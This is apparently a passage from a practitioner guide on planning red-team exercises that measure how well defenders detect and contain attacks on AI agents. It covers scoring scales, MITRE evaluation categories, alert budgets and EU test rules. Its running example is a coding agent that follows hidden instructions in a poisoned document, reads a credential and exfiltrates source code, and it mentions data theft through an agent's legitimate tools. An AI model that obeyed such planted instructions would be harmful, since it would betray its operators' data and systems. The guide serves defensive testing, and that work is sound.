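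The application discarded the document's text, so step 1 left no usable record. Steps 2 and 3 left records that no rule checked. An analyst closed the alert at step 4 as a false positive because coding agents often download software from new addresses. The analyst took the credential alert seriously, but the copying began before anyone revoked the credential. The alert at step 6 led the SOC to block the attacker's server, but the attacker already had some of the code.

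All three percentages are correct, but a manager who hears only "83% coverage" will get a very different impression from one who hears "33%". Reporting all three also shows where to spend money. The company missed one step because it had no record, two because it had no working rule, and one at triage.

The 33% is not the chance of containing an attack. Defenders don't have to act at every step, and one effective action before the harm is enough. Suppose they had a one-in-three chance of containing the attack at each of the first five steps, and that these chances were independent. The chance of containing it somewhere before the copying began would then be:

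1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

The assumption of independence is much too optimistic, because the same tired analyst may handle all the alerts and one missing log can hide several steps. Estimating the probability of containment from a coverage figure therefore requires more evidence.

### Why the list matters more than the percentage

If the SOC had planned the exercise from ATT&CK alone, the list would have contained only steps 3 to 6. With the same defences, record coverage would have been 100%, alert coverage 75% and the share of steps acted on 50%. Coverage also changes if the planner divides the steps differently. If the copying counted as three steps (finding the code, packing it and sending it) and each raised an alert, alert coverage would rise from 3 of 6 to 5 of 8, or 63%. Anyone who compares two coverage figures needs to see both lists.

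Attackers can carry out the same technique in several ways, so even a shared list of techniques can hide large differences. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) criticises the coloured charts on which security teams mark an ATT&CK technique green once they have a rule for it. Feffer's example is a scheduled task, an instruction to Windows to run a program later. An attacker can create one from the command line, through the PowerShell scripting language or by changing the Windows registry directly, and each method leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known variants and the rules detect two, the usual chart would show it as green, while Feffer would report coverage of 2 out of 8.

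Feffer also measures each rule's robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, and its precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one file name is precise, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. A rule that fires on every outside connection is hard to avoid but nearly useless on a developer's machine. Summaries on the *Blog Posts* page of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE centre where Feffer works, report that a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon also found that high coverage of techniques could hide gaps in the variants detected.

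The coding agent has a similar gap at step 6. The company's rule flags a large transfer to an unknown address, but ATLAS also includes theft through an agent's own tools. Zenity, the security company that worked with MITRE on these techniques, explains that the agent puts sensitive information into an apparently legitimate action, such as sending an email or editing a document. The data then travels through an approved service, perhaps in small amounts, so the rule would probably not fire. The red team should therefore test at least two variants of any step on which the company relies heavily. Prompt injection needs even more, because an attacker can word the same instruction in more ways than anyone can list.

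Feffer's method would not yet solve this for AI applications. It counts only variants that someone has already identified, and it maps log fields from two Windows sources, not from records of prompts or tool calls. SANS, a security training organisation, also warns that a detection rule that was sound three years ago may miss today's variant entirely. A coding agent can change much faster, since a new tool or model may alter how it carries out the same task.

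It also matters which steps are covered. Two companies that each raise an alert at one of the six steps both score 17%, but the company alerted at step 4 has time to prevent the theft, while the one alerted at step 6 may only be able to investigate it. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that when attackers use AI to work at machine speed, sensitive data may be gone before the alert reaches the SOC.

The last step is still worth covering because attackers can reach the source code by many routes, but they all have to get it out. A rule there can catch an attack by a route that nobody predicted, and it tends to give clearer evidence of harm. The company also needs at least one earlier alert, when someone can still stop the copying within the exercise's time limit.

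### Records that AI deployments often lack

CyberDefenders claims that most teams have blind spots in the AI-specific parts of ATLAS because nobody logs queries to the model or audits its prompts and tool calls. It offers no survey to support this, and it sells training to the people who would fix the problem. A planner can still easily foresee four kinds of missing information from the way agents work, and check for them before the red team starts.

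The most obvious record is the prompt, meaning everything the model received, including the documents it read. Companies have reasons not to keep it. A coding agent's prompts may contain private source code, passwords that a developer pasted in by mistake and personal data from a test file, so a complete archive would be an attractive target for attackers. Storage also costs money. An agent that calls its model 50 times per task and sends 400 kilobytes each time would produce 200 gigabytes a day at 10,000 tasks. Agents commonly resend earlier text with each call, so much of that may be repetition, and a company that stored only the new text would need far less space.

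The company could get some of the benefit without a permanent archive by keeping the full text for a few days under strict access rules, then keeping only each document's address, time of reading and hash. The hash can later confirm that the agent read a particular version of a document, but the hidden instruction can't be recovered from it if the attacker has changed the page and no copy survives. At step 1 the company might then be able to identify the source but not explain the attack, and it should state in the plan beforehand whether that counts.

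The log may also record a tool call without its cause. The record at step 2 shows that the agent asked to run a command, but the agent may have read forty files and web pages beforehand. If each log uses its own identifiers, an analyst has to match entries by time, which is slow and unreliable when many agents are running. Recording the same task number with the developer's request, the documents, the tool calls and the process starts would make this much easier. The analyst could then see what the agent had read before it acted, but not which sentence made it act. To find out, investigators may have to rerun the task without the suspicious document, and one rerun may not be enough because agents vary from run to run.

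The coding agent uses the developer's account, so the credential access at step 5 looks like something the developer did. If an analyst calls to ask whether the developer was just working on the repository, the developer may truthfully say yes, and the analyst may close the alert. A dishonest employee could also blame the agent for a theft. Giving the agent a separate identity, and logging that identity with the name of the person who started the task, would avoid both problems. It would also let the SOC suspend the agent without locking the developer out.

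Some evidence may exist only at the model provider. The provider may know that one of its filters flagged a request, or that someone is using the company's access key from an unfamiliar place. Zenity describes SesameOp, an ATLAS case study in which attackers sent commands to their malicious program through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that software uses to communicate with OpenAI's models. A company that normally uses such a service would see traffic to a familiar address and have little reason for suspicion, unless it inspected the contents or noticed that the wrong program was making the connection.

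Before the exercise, the customer should ask the provider which records it can get, how to request them and how long delivery takes. WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, guidance from the Western Australian government, says that vendors should report their detection coverage monthly and incidents within 24 hours. Reports on that schedule would help an investigation but would probably come too late to stop the coding agent, which could finish all six steps in minutes. If the defenders cannot get a provider's record in time to use it, the plan should list it separately and leave it out of the coverage figure.

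## Setting the success criteria before the test

Once the attack and its expected records are written down, the control team has to decide which results will count as a success. This team is the few people in the tested organisation who know about the exercise and can stop it. Whether the red team got in and whether an alert fired are poor measures of how well the defenders did, though they are tempting because they are quick to check.

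Whether the red team gets in is a poor success criterion for a test of detection and response. CISA's red team got into both organisations in its 2026 advisory, but one security operations centre repeatedly cut it off and the other never responded. The criterion is meaningless in an assumed breach, where the organisation lets the red team in. With an AI agent it also rewards luck, because an organisation can pass when its email agent happens to ignore the red team's hidden instructions.

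"An alert fired" is too weak a success criterion, because a rule that flagged every session would meet it in every exercise. The alert might also concern an unrelated event that afternoon, arrive after the data has gone, or go unanswered, as the alerts at CISA's Organisation A did. PIVOT, a test of security products that the British company SE Labs began in July 2026, distinguishes between some of the cases in which an alert could fire. According to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026), it separates products that identify an attack, those that interrupt it before serious harm is possible, and those that detect it but let the attacker carry on.

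Like the list of expected records, the criteria should be written and dated before the first attack action, because people have a stake in the result. If the company kept only a hash of the poisoned document, for example, the SOC will want to count the hash as a record after a bad exercise and the red team won't, and both can argue honestly. A sentence in the criteria, written the week before, settles whether the hash counts. If the exercise turns up something important that no criterion covers, the team can describe it separately without changing the score.

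### A scale for each step

A five-level scale records more detail than a yes or no. The table applies the scale to the step where the coding agent's command reads a stored credential. The last column gives the nearest category in the latest ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE tests commercial security products by emulating real attackers.

| Level | Result | Example at the credential step | Nearest MITRE category |
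|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No record | No log shows that anything read the file | None |
| 1 | Record only | A log shows the access, but no rule checked it | None |
| 2 | Alert without context | "Unusual activity on virtual machine 14" | General |
| 3 | Alert that names the behaviour | "Coding agent's process read a stored credential", with the file and task number | Tactic or Technique |
| 4 | Alert acted on | An analyst reads the alert and has the credential revoked | No detection category |

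A few rules help two scorers agree. Level 1 requires a record that the defenders can retrieve in time to use. Closing an alert as a false positive doesn't count as acting on it, so that step stays at level 2 or 3. Analysts sometimes act on a vague alert, so the scorer should note the alert's content as well as the analysts' response. If the agent ignores the hidden instruction, the scorer should mark the later steps "not assessed".

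A stored record is enough for some routine actions, so not every step needs to reach Level 4. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, makes this point about techniques that staff also use in legitimate work. The security company ESET similarly defends its 66.67% detection score in MITRE's 2025 round. It says its engineers chose not to pursue full coverage because an analyst under pressure needs a few clear alerts, not a label on every action.

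ESET has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the reasoning is sound for a coding agent, which runs commands all day. However, it works only if the organisation specifies before the test which steps shouldn't trigger an alert. Otherwise it can excuse any step it missed by saying it never wanted an alert for it.

For the coding agent, the company might require level 1 for the document, the tool call and the command, and level 3 for the outside server and the credential. It would also require level 4 for at least one of those two alerts before any copying starts.

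### What MITRE's evaluations count

The latest results come from the Enterprise 2025 round, which MITRE (2025) published on 10 December 2025. Eleven vendors took part. MITRE emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. Neither scenario involved an attack on an AI agent, so the round is useful here for its grading method.

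MITRE divided the two attacks into 90 sub-steps and graded each product on each one. The security company Sophos, a participant, explains the categories:

- Technique: an alert identifies the method the attacker used, with evidence of who, what, when, where, how and why.
- Tactic: an alert identifies the attacker's purpose but not the method.
- General: an alert marks the activity as potentially suspicious or malicious.
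- None: the attack step worked and the product raised no alert.
- Not Assessed: MITRE could not run the test, for example because of a technical limitation.

General is a little stricter than level 2, because MITRE expects it to come with some evidence. The larger difference is at the bottom of the scale, where a product gets None whether it recorded nothing or kept a perfect record that no rule checked. MITRE used to separate the two, and Palo Alto Networks' *Exploring Detection Tests in MITRE Round 4* describes a 2022 round with a Telemetry category for records alone. An organisation needs that distinction because it has to buy or configure a sensor if nothing was recorded, and write a rule if the record went unchecked.

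The detection categories also do not cover the response. MITRE lets the attack run uninterrupted during the detection tests and uses separate protection tests to check whether the product blocks an attack automatically. In the 2024 round, MITRE graded protection as either None or Blocked and noted how far the attack had progressed (Palo Alto Networks, *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*). This is the closest equivalent to level 4, but the software does the blocking, so an organisation learns nothing about its analysts. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) supplements MITRE's step-by-step results with an analysis of the attack as a whole.

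The 2025 scores also vary widely with the counting rule. Sophos advertises 100% detection, with 86 of the 90 sub-steps at the Technique level. According to a footnote, these results come from the "Configuration Change" run, which takes place after vendors have seen their first results and adjusted their products. *EDR und XDR*, from the German magazine IT-Administrator, counted only Technique and Tactic detections that needed no configuration change. By that count, three products scored 89 or 90, the median was 33 and the lowest score was 10.

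Both ways of counting are legitimate. The strict count shows whether a product detects the attack without changes. The later run shows whether the vendor can get the product to detect the attack after learning what to look for, which helps a customer only if someone there can do the same tuning. An organisation faces the same choice if an analyst writes a new rule halfway through an exercise and the red team repeats the step. The second result is worth recording, but in a separate column.

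The denominator of a detection rate needs the same care. In MITRE's 2021 round, a single attack step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give a rate above 100%. IT-Administrator warns that MITRE has redesigned its measures several times since then, and that results from different rounds are not comparable.

MITRE has counted false alarms since 2024. It includes harmless actions in its attack scenarios and counts an alert on one as a false alarm. IT-Administrator counted 40 false alarms across the products in the 2025 round. Three products had none, while one in the top third for detection had twelve. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate for everyday use, because MITRE's harmless actions are a small, hand-picked sample of what staff do in a working day.

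One of the 2025 protection tests contained only harmless activity. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, any block during this test was a false positive, and Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked something. Cybereason still advertised 100% accuracy. Its claim could be true if it counts only alerts in the detection scenarios, which is a good reason to define a false alarm before the exercise. MITRE dropped another protection test because it was too hard to tell the attacker's changes to a login system from an administrator's normal work. A control team may find some of an agent's actions equally ambiguous, and it should leave those steps out of the pass mark.

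### Containment has to come before the harm

The time to detect runs from the first attack action to the first correct alert. A short one helps, but the defenders succeed only if:

time to contain < time to objective

In one run against the coding agent, the clock starts when the agent reads the poisoned document:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads the document |
| 12 | An alert reports that the agent's process read a credential |
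| 30 | An analyst decides that the alert is real |
| 45 | The attacker has a complete copy of the source code |
| 55 | An engineer revokes the credential |

Detection passes because the alert was correct, identified the behaviour and came 33 minutes before the attacker had the code. Containment came ten minutes too late, so the response fails. If the company had measured only its time to detect, it would have reported a good result despite losing its source code.

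The alert waited 18 minutes for a correct judgement, and the revocation came 25 minutes later. Halving the time to detect would have saved six minutes, which isn't enough. Cutting the delay after triage from 25 minutes to 10 would have brought containment forward to minute 40.

For these times to be meaningful, the control team must define when the clock starts and what counts as reaching the objective. It is fairer to start the clock when the agent reads the attacker's document than when the attacker published it, which may have been weeks earlier, because the company could not have seen anything until the agent read it. The objective needs defining because the attacker might receive the first file at minute 40 and the last at minute 45, and for some companies losing the first file is already a disaster.

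If the defenders stop the red team before it reaches its objective, the exercise can't show how long the attack would have taken. The red team should therefore rehearse the attack in an undefended copy of the deployment. Suppose that in the fastest rehearsal it starts copying data out at minute 40. The control team can then work backwards and require a correct alert by minute 15, a correct judgement by minute 25, a decision to act by minute 30 and an end to the attacker's access by minute 35, which leaves five minutes to spare. If the targets were instead chosen separately for each team, every team could meet its target and the attacker could still take the data.

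Rehearsals go out of date as attackers speed up. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports how long AI models took to break into a simulated company network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to gain administrative control of the research systems, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. In a typical run, a SOC that needed a full day to contain an intruder would have stopped the older model before it gained control, but not the newer one. A SOC also shouldn't aim for the median time, because half the runs finish sooner.

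These figures don't measure detection, because the network had automated endpoint protection but no security operations center and nobody to respond. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. An agent inside a company already has access that these models had to gain, so an attacker who controls it may need only minutes.

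Averages across steps or incidents can also mislead. Field Effect (2026), a company that monitors its customers' networks, claims an 11-minute mean time to detect in MITRE's 2024 evaluation and an 18-second median time to detect in general. Both figures may be accurate, since they use different averages and presumably different events. But a SOC that detects five attacks after one minute each and a sixth after an hour also has a mean of about 11 minutes, even though the sixth attacker had an hour to work. The control team should therefore report the times for each run of an exercise.

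### How the stages multiply

The table traces 1,000 attacks from record to containment, with an assumed success rate for each stage. Escalation here means that the case reaches someone with authority, who then decides to act.

| Stage | Success rate, given success at the stage before | Attacks still on course for containment |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0.9 | 900 |
| Alerting | 0.8 | 720 |
| Triage | 0.7 | 504 |
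| Escalation | 0.9 | 454 |
| Timely containment | 0.8 | 363 |

The overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.36

The company contains 36% of the attacks in time. To contain 80%, it would need about 96% at every stage.

Triage has the most room for improvement. If triage were perfect, the overall rate would rise to 52%. Perfect alerting or perfect containment would raise it to 45%, and perfect recording or escalation to only 40%. The choice of stage matters less for small improvements. Adding ten percentage points to triage brings the overall rate to about 41%, compared with 40% for recording. If the company can improve recording in an afternoon by changing a setting, but needs two new analysts to improve triage, it should start with the setting.

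Improving one stage can also make the next one worse. A more sensitive rule might raise the alerting rate from 0.8 to 0.9, but the extra false alarms might lower the rate of correct triage from 0.7 to 0.6. The overall rate would then fall slightly, to 35%.

This calculation works only with conditional rates, meaning that each rate counts only the attacks that got through the previous stage. The analysts in the table correctly judged 504 of the 720 attacks that raised an alert, or 70%. That is about 50% of all 1,000 attacks, but 280 of those raised no alert for the analysts to judge. Multiplying the five shares of all attacks (90%, 72%, 50%, 45% and 36%) would count the early failures repeatedly and give about 5%.

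Published figures often need converting into a conditional alerting rate, the share of logged attacks that raise an alert. *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (Picus Security, 2026) reports that organisations logged 58% of the company's simulated attacks and raised alerts for 14%. If every alert came from a logged attack, the conditional rate is 14 ÷ 58, or about 24%. Picus sells these simulations, and the customers who run them may not be typical. Still, the wide gap suggests that many organisations would gain more from writing alert rules for the logs they already have than from collecting more logs.

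The conditional rates must also be measured under realistic conditions. Analysts who correctly judge 95% of the sample alerts in a training course may do much worse with an ambiguous alert about an agent at three in the morning. A company will rarely have enough exercises to estimate all five rates well, and an attack that raises several alerts gives the defenders more than one chance. The product of the rates is therefore more useful for finding the weak stage than for forecasting.

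### False alarms and the alert budget

Triage rates depend heavily on how many false alarms the analysts receive. For example, a large customer-service agent might handle 200,000 sessions a day, two of them malicious, where a session is one customer's request and everything the agent does about it. A detection rule that catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

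True alerts per day: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

False alerts per day: 199,998 × 0.005 ≈ 1,000

The analysts therefore get about 1,000 false alerts and 2 true ones, so any given alert has about a 0.2% chance of being real. The rule is not especially bad, but harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the attacks do.

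A company can work out how many alerts it can afford from its staff time:

alerts per day = analysts × minutes each has for triage ÷ minutes per alert

Three analysts who each have six hours a day for triage, and need ten minutes per alert, can handle 108 alerts a day. The ten minutes is an assumption, and each company should time its own analysts. To stay within that capacity, the rule may wrongly flag no more than about 106 of the 200,000 sessions, or 0.05%, roughly a tenth of its present rate. If the analysts also have to watch laptops and servers, leaving only a quarter of their triage time for the agent, the limit falls to about 0.01%.

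The analysts have time to open only 108 of the 1,000 alerts. If they pick at random, the chance that they open a particular real alert is about 11%. Replacing the 0.7 for triage in the earlier calculation with that figure lowers the overall rate from 36% to less than 6%, even if the analysts correctly judge every alert they open.

One remedy is a second check that examines only the flagged sessions. If it keeps 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, the analysts get about 50 false alerts a day, well within the budget, and the combined detection rate falls from 95% to about 86%. The company has to measure the second check's two rates on sessions that the original rule has already flagged, because flagged sessions are odder than ordinary ones and probably harder to tell apart.

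Security products can also group related alerts into one case. In MITRE's 2025 round, Forrester found that some products produced a handful of alerts per scenario and others hundreds, but those with few alerts had not necessarily detected less. The year before, one product raised more than a million alerts over three scenarios, according to IT-Administrator. Grouping helps when many alerts come from one attack, but it helps much less with 1,000 false alarms from 1,000 unrelated customers.

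False alarms are already a serious problem in conventional security. According to IT-Administrator, 73% of respondents to a December 2025 SANS survey named them as their biggest challenge, up from 64% the year before. William Booth, who managed MITRE's evaluations, says in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates in the 2024 round.

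An exercise will make a rule look better than it is, because the red team adds attacks to the day's traffic. With 20 malicious sessions instead of 2, nearly 2% of alerts would be real, about ten times the usual share. The control team should count false alarms over ordinary working days before the exercise. It also has to decide how to count alerts about harmless mistakes, such as an agent opening a file it didn't need. The SOC may be glad to know about these, but each alert takes the same ten minutes, so they should count against the budget.

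### The scorecard

The scorecard below is for the coding agent. Its time limits come from the rehearsal in which copying starts at minute 40. Another organisation would choose different limits, but it should fill in every cell before the exercise.

| Criterion | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Usable records of all six steps | Gaps only in the document, tool call or command | No usable record of the outside server, credential or copying |
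| First correct alert | By minute 15, and names the behaviour | By minute 15 without context, or later but before copying starts | After copying starts, or never |
| Triage | Analyst judges the attack real by minute 25 | Correct judgement, but later | Analyst dismisses the alert or never opens it |
| Escalation | Someone with authority decides to act by minute 30 | Decision comes later | Nobody decides |
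| Containment | Attacker's access ends before any code leaves | Access ends during the copying | Attacker gets a complete copy |
| False alarms in the two weeks before | Within the alert budget every day | Over budget on one or two days | Over budget on three or more days |
| Reconstruction | Defenders establish which document started the attack and which files left, if any | They establish one of the two | They establish neither |

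Reconstruction is on the list because the company needs to know what it lost in time to meet any deadline for telling customers or regulators. If the attack stops for a reason unrelated to the defenders, such as the agent's task running out of time, the containment row is marked "not assessed". The control team may want several runs before it relies on any row.

The earlier run passes on the first correct alert, which came at minute 12. It gets a partial on triage, because the judgement came at minute 30, and fails on containment. The company should treat the whole exercise as a failure, since the attacker got everything. A simple rule for combining the rows is that the exercise fails if containment fails, and passes only if containment passes and no other row fails.

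The criteria should also cover what happens after the test, because agreement on that is much easier to get before anyone knows the result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends using such measures to decide whether to release a system. It recommends evidence about the process, such as how complete the agent's records are, as well as about the outcome. For the coding agent, the control team could agree with management that after a failure on containment, the agent loses access to private code until it passes a repeat exercise.

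Managers often ask for a single score, which is easy to follow from year to year and prevents a team from choosing its best result for the summary. When a tester publishes no overall score, others may calculate flattering ones, as vendors have done with MITRE's results. MITRE has announced "a unified scoring framework" for its 2026 round. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), by AV-Comparatives, which certifies security products, reports a pass mark of 92% on a combined measure, up from 90% when the test began. A buyer can use this pass mark without reading a table for each product.

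For an organisation's own exercise, a single score hides too much. If each row of the scorecard were worth one point, a company that passed everything except containment would score 86% even though it lost its source code. The five levels shouldn't be averaged across steps either, because one step at level 0 and another at level 4 average to level 2, the same as two steps that each produced a vague alert nobody acted on.

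Averages can also hide a complete gap. According to IT-Administrator, one product in the 2025 round had no Technique or Tactic detections in the cloud scenario but 23 out of 28 in the other. Its total of 23 out of 90 would suggest it was mediocre in both. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives a similar example from Picus's data. Defences blocked a well-known tool for stealing credentials 94% of the time when it used its most familiar method, but only 17% and 3% of the time when it looked for credentials in two other places. The average of the three is 38%, but an attacker would choose the method that was blocked only 3% of the time.

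If a manager will read only one number, the control team could give the margin, which is the time to objective minus the time to contain. In the run against the coding agent, it was minus ten minutes. The margin concerns the harm itself, and a negative figure is hard to mistake for a good result. But it leaves out false alarms, so a company could improve it by adding alerts, even if there were eventually so many that analysts stopped reading them.

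## Running the exercise without warning the defenders or harming others

Once the success criteria are fixed, the control team has to decide whether to tell the defenders, whether to attack the live deployment or a copy, where in the attack path to start, and whether people or an AI system will play the attacker. Each choice changes what the result means, so anyone who reports a time to detect should also report these choices.

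### Unannounced or open

In an unannounced exercise, only the control team, the red team and a few senior managers know that the attack is a simulation. The defenders behave as they normally would, so the exercise tests people as well as software, including whether an analyst opens the alert, finds the agent's owner and is willing to switch the agent off. The exercise must be kept secret for weeks, and defenders who believe the attack is real may shut down something that customers need. The defenders also don't learn which steps they missed until the exercise ends.

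A purple-team exercise finds and repairs more gaps per day. The red team has the coding agent run a command, the SOC looks for the record, someone writes a rule, and the red team repeats the command to see whether the rule fires. An afternoon might be enough to add alerts for the two steps in the coding agent's attack that left a record but raised no alert. But the response times from such a session don't show how quickly analysts would respond to an unannounced attack, because they were waiting for the alert and knew it wasn't a false alarm.

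An organisation that can run both an unannounced and an announced exercise should normally start with the unannounced one, as CISA did in SILENTSHIELD, because it can't get an accurate baseline once the defenders have studied the attack. If nobody reads the agent's logs yet, it makes sense to start with the announced exercise, since an unannounced one would only confirm that the logs go unread.

### The live deployment or a copy

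A copy of the deployment lacks the live system's traffic, false alarms and staff on shift. An alert that appears among 1,000 others on an ordinary day will be the only one on the screen in the copy, and there may be nobody assigned to watch that screen. The copy may also lack the agent's stored memory, connected tools and years of untidy documents, any of which could change what the agent does with a hidden instruction.

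A copy is still the right place for anything that could do lasting damage, and for the rehearsals that establish the time to objective. For the coding agent, the company could run the attack through the live agent and the live SOC, but plant a worthless repository for the red team to steal and a credential that opens nothing else. The defenders would see the same events as in a real theft. The planted repository must look ordinary, because the result would be spoiled if an analyst or a rule identified it as bait.

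### The whole path or an assumed breach

Starting from the poisoned document tests every step, including whether anyone notices the document, but it makes the exercise depend on whether the agent follows the hidden instruction. If it does so in one attempt out of twenty, the red team will need about 200 attempts to get ten complete attacks. Each failed attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice something.

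With an assumed breach, the red team directs the agent's actions and gets ten complete attacks from ten runs. The team learns nothing about the document step, and the attack takes less time than a real one would, so the control team has to set new time limits. The company could split the work by making the 200 attempts in a copy, to measure how often the application records the document and raises an alert, and then testing the later steps in the live deployment with ten assumed-breach runs.

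### Human or AI attackers

Human testers are slow and expensive, but they can stop and ask when they come across a system they don't recognise. An AI red team can repeat an attack through the night, and it tests whether the defenders could keep up with a criminal who also uses AI. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests new AI models for their developers, describes a typical evaluation as at least thousands of simulated attacks with results due in 48 to 72 hours. At that speed nobody can watch every action, and in 2026 AI attackers in several such evaluations broke into real companies.

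### The procedure that financial regulators use

Financial regulators have the most developed procedure for attacking a live organisation safely. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the British scheme, CBEST, which has four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. The Bank of England (2023) describes CBEST as live tests that assess the detection and response capabilities of systemically important institutions by simulating the most relevant attacks.

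A sister scheme, STAR-FS, makes the assessment of detection and response optional. According to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024), the firm that carried out the attack completes the assessment using a list of capability indicators. The attackers are well placed to know what there was to detect, but they need the defenders' records to find out what the analysts saw.

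In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, which simulates an attack on live systems using intelligence about real attackers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards. It follows the method and structure of TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests, and makes much of its practice law. The firms include the largest banks, as well as payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, though an authority can exempt a firm if the test isn't justified.

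The firm appoints a control team, which under the regulation should be as small as possible, with members senior enough to have access to the management board. Apart from them, only the board, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test, and where possible they refer to it by a code name. The defenders must not know, because a warning would make them more alert than usual.

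The threat intelligence provider spends about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers, and the control team lead then picks at least three attack scenarios. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the firm's systems or data. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report to the control team at least once a week during it.

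The control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them go on to the next step. The plan lists possible leg-ups with deadlines, and the testers' final report must list the ones they received. This is a sensible compromise between a full path and an assumed breach, because it gives the first step a fair trial without letting one good barrier use up the whole 12 weeks. For the coding agent, the plan might allow the testers two weeks to get the agent to follow instructions in a document, after which the control team would let them direct the agent themselves.

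If the defenders catch the testers early, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the two sides may work together for part of the test. The regulation suggests three methods for this:

- In "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers, who then resume the attack.
- "War gaming" tests strategic decisions in more complex scenarios.
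- In a "collaborative proof-of-concept", both sides check a particular security measure together.

After the attack, the control team lead tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to submit their report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the defenders must submit theirs, and the two sides must replay the attack together and hold a purple-team exercise, which can cover attacks that the testers had no chance to try. A firm that uses all the time allowed will spend at least 26 weeks on the test, from the start of the intelligence work to the end of the replay, and preparation can add several months.

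The regulation doesn't mention AI. It defines the scope of a test by the firm's critical or important functions and the computer systems that support them, so an AI agent that helps to process payments would be in scope if the firm selected payments for the test, but one that summarises meetings probably wouldn't. One of the scenarios may be based on a fictional, forward-looking threat, so it could cover a type of attack on AI agents that no criminal group has yet carried out. The testers' required skills include social engineering and exploit development but nothing specific to AI, so a bank could meet every requirement with a team that has never attacked an AI agent.

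A company that only wants to test its coding agent doesn't need 12 weeks for an attack that takes 40 minutes. A long test might even be harder to interpret, because the company may replace the agent's model halfway through, leaving the control team with results for two different agents. The secrecy rules, the planned leg-ups and the compulsory replay take much less effort and are worth copying.

### The log of the red team's actions

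Counting the attacks that the defenders missed requires a complete list of attacks. Suppose the SOC reports nine detections after an exercise. The red team's log contains 30 actions, six of which failed because the agent refused them. Seven of the nine detections match actions that worked, so the defenders detected 7 of 24, or 29%. The two unmatched detections are either false alarms or signs of a real intruder, and comparing the detections with the log shows the company which ones to investigate.

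The European regulation requires a comparison of this kind. The testers report the attack paths and techniques they tried, successful or not, and the defenders then list what they detected at each step, with the matching log entries. The regulation doesn't require the testers' report to include exact times, though, so a bank could comply and still be unable to calculate its time to detect.

An entry for the coding agent could look like this:

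| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:11:40 UTC |
| Step and action | Step 5, action 17 |
| Machine and account | Virtual machine 14, agent's account |
| What ran | Full text of the command |
| Destination | None |
| Result | Planted credential read |
| Help from the control team | None |
| Left behind | One temporary file |

The red team and the SOC should set their clocks from the same source. If the red team's clock is four minutes fast, a detection that took 12 minutes will be recorded as taking eight.

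An agent complicates the log because it acts on its own after it reads the document. The red team knows when it published the document but not what the agent did next. The control team therefore needs its own copy of the agent's tool calls and commands, from a recorder that the SOC doesn't use. Relying on the SOC's records instead would leave any action the SOC failed to record out of both the list of attacks and the list of detections, so record coverage would come out at 100% however poor the logging was.

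### Telling the test from a real attack

A company is still a target for real attackers during an exercise. If the control team wrongly dismisses an alert as part of the test, nobody responds to a real intruder. If the team never intervenes, the SOC may call the police or warn customers about a theft that did not happen. The European regulation deals with the second problem by requiring that the control team be told of any detection and contain the escalation if necessary.

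The simplest arrangement is to put one member of the control team on the SOC's normal escalation path. When an analyst reports an attack, this person compares the time, machine, account and destination with the red team's log. If they match, the person says nothing and lets the response continue until it is about to affect someone outside the company. If they don't match, the control team pauses the test and asks the red team for an explanation. If none arrives within, say, ten minutes, the company treats the alert as a real attack.

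Analysts shouldn't be able to find out early that an alert belongs to a test. If they can, they will start to ask whether an alert is a test before they act on it, and they may hesitate during the next real attack.

Red teams on conventional networks can put a secret marker in their traffic so that the control team can recognise it. This is riskier with an AI agent, because the model reads the marker and may behave differently. The red team can instead give the control team a list of the poisoned documents' hashes, which identifies the documents without changing their text.

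The control team also needs to plan for the model provider and any contracted monitoring firm. A provider that sees attack traffic may suspend the company's account. That would be a real detection, but it could also stop every other agent the company runs. The control team should check beforehand that the provider's terms permit the test and agree on one person there who can be told. Under the European regulation, staff at outside providers can count as defenders, and the secrecy arrangements apply to them too.

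### Stop conditions, personal data and clean-up

Under the European regulation, the control team lead may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances, when it threatens data, property or critical services at the firm, its suppliers or other firms. The required risk assessment covers damage by the defenders as well as by the testers, since an analyst who disconnects the wrong server can interrupt a service just as thoroughly as an attacker. For an AI deployment, the control team could agree on more specific conditions:

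| Event | Response |
|---|---|
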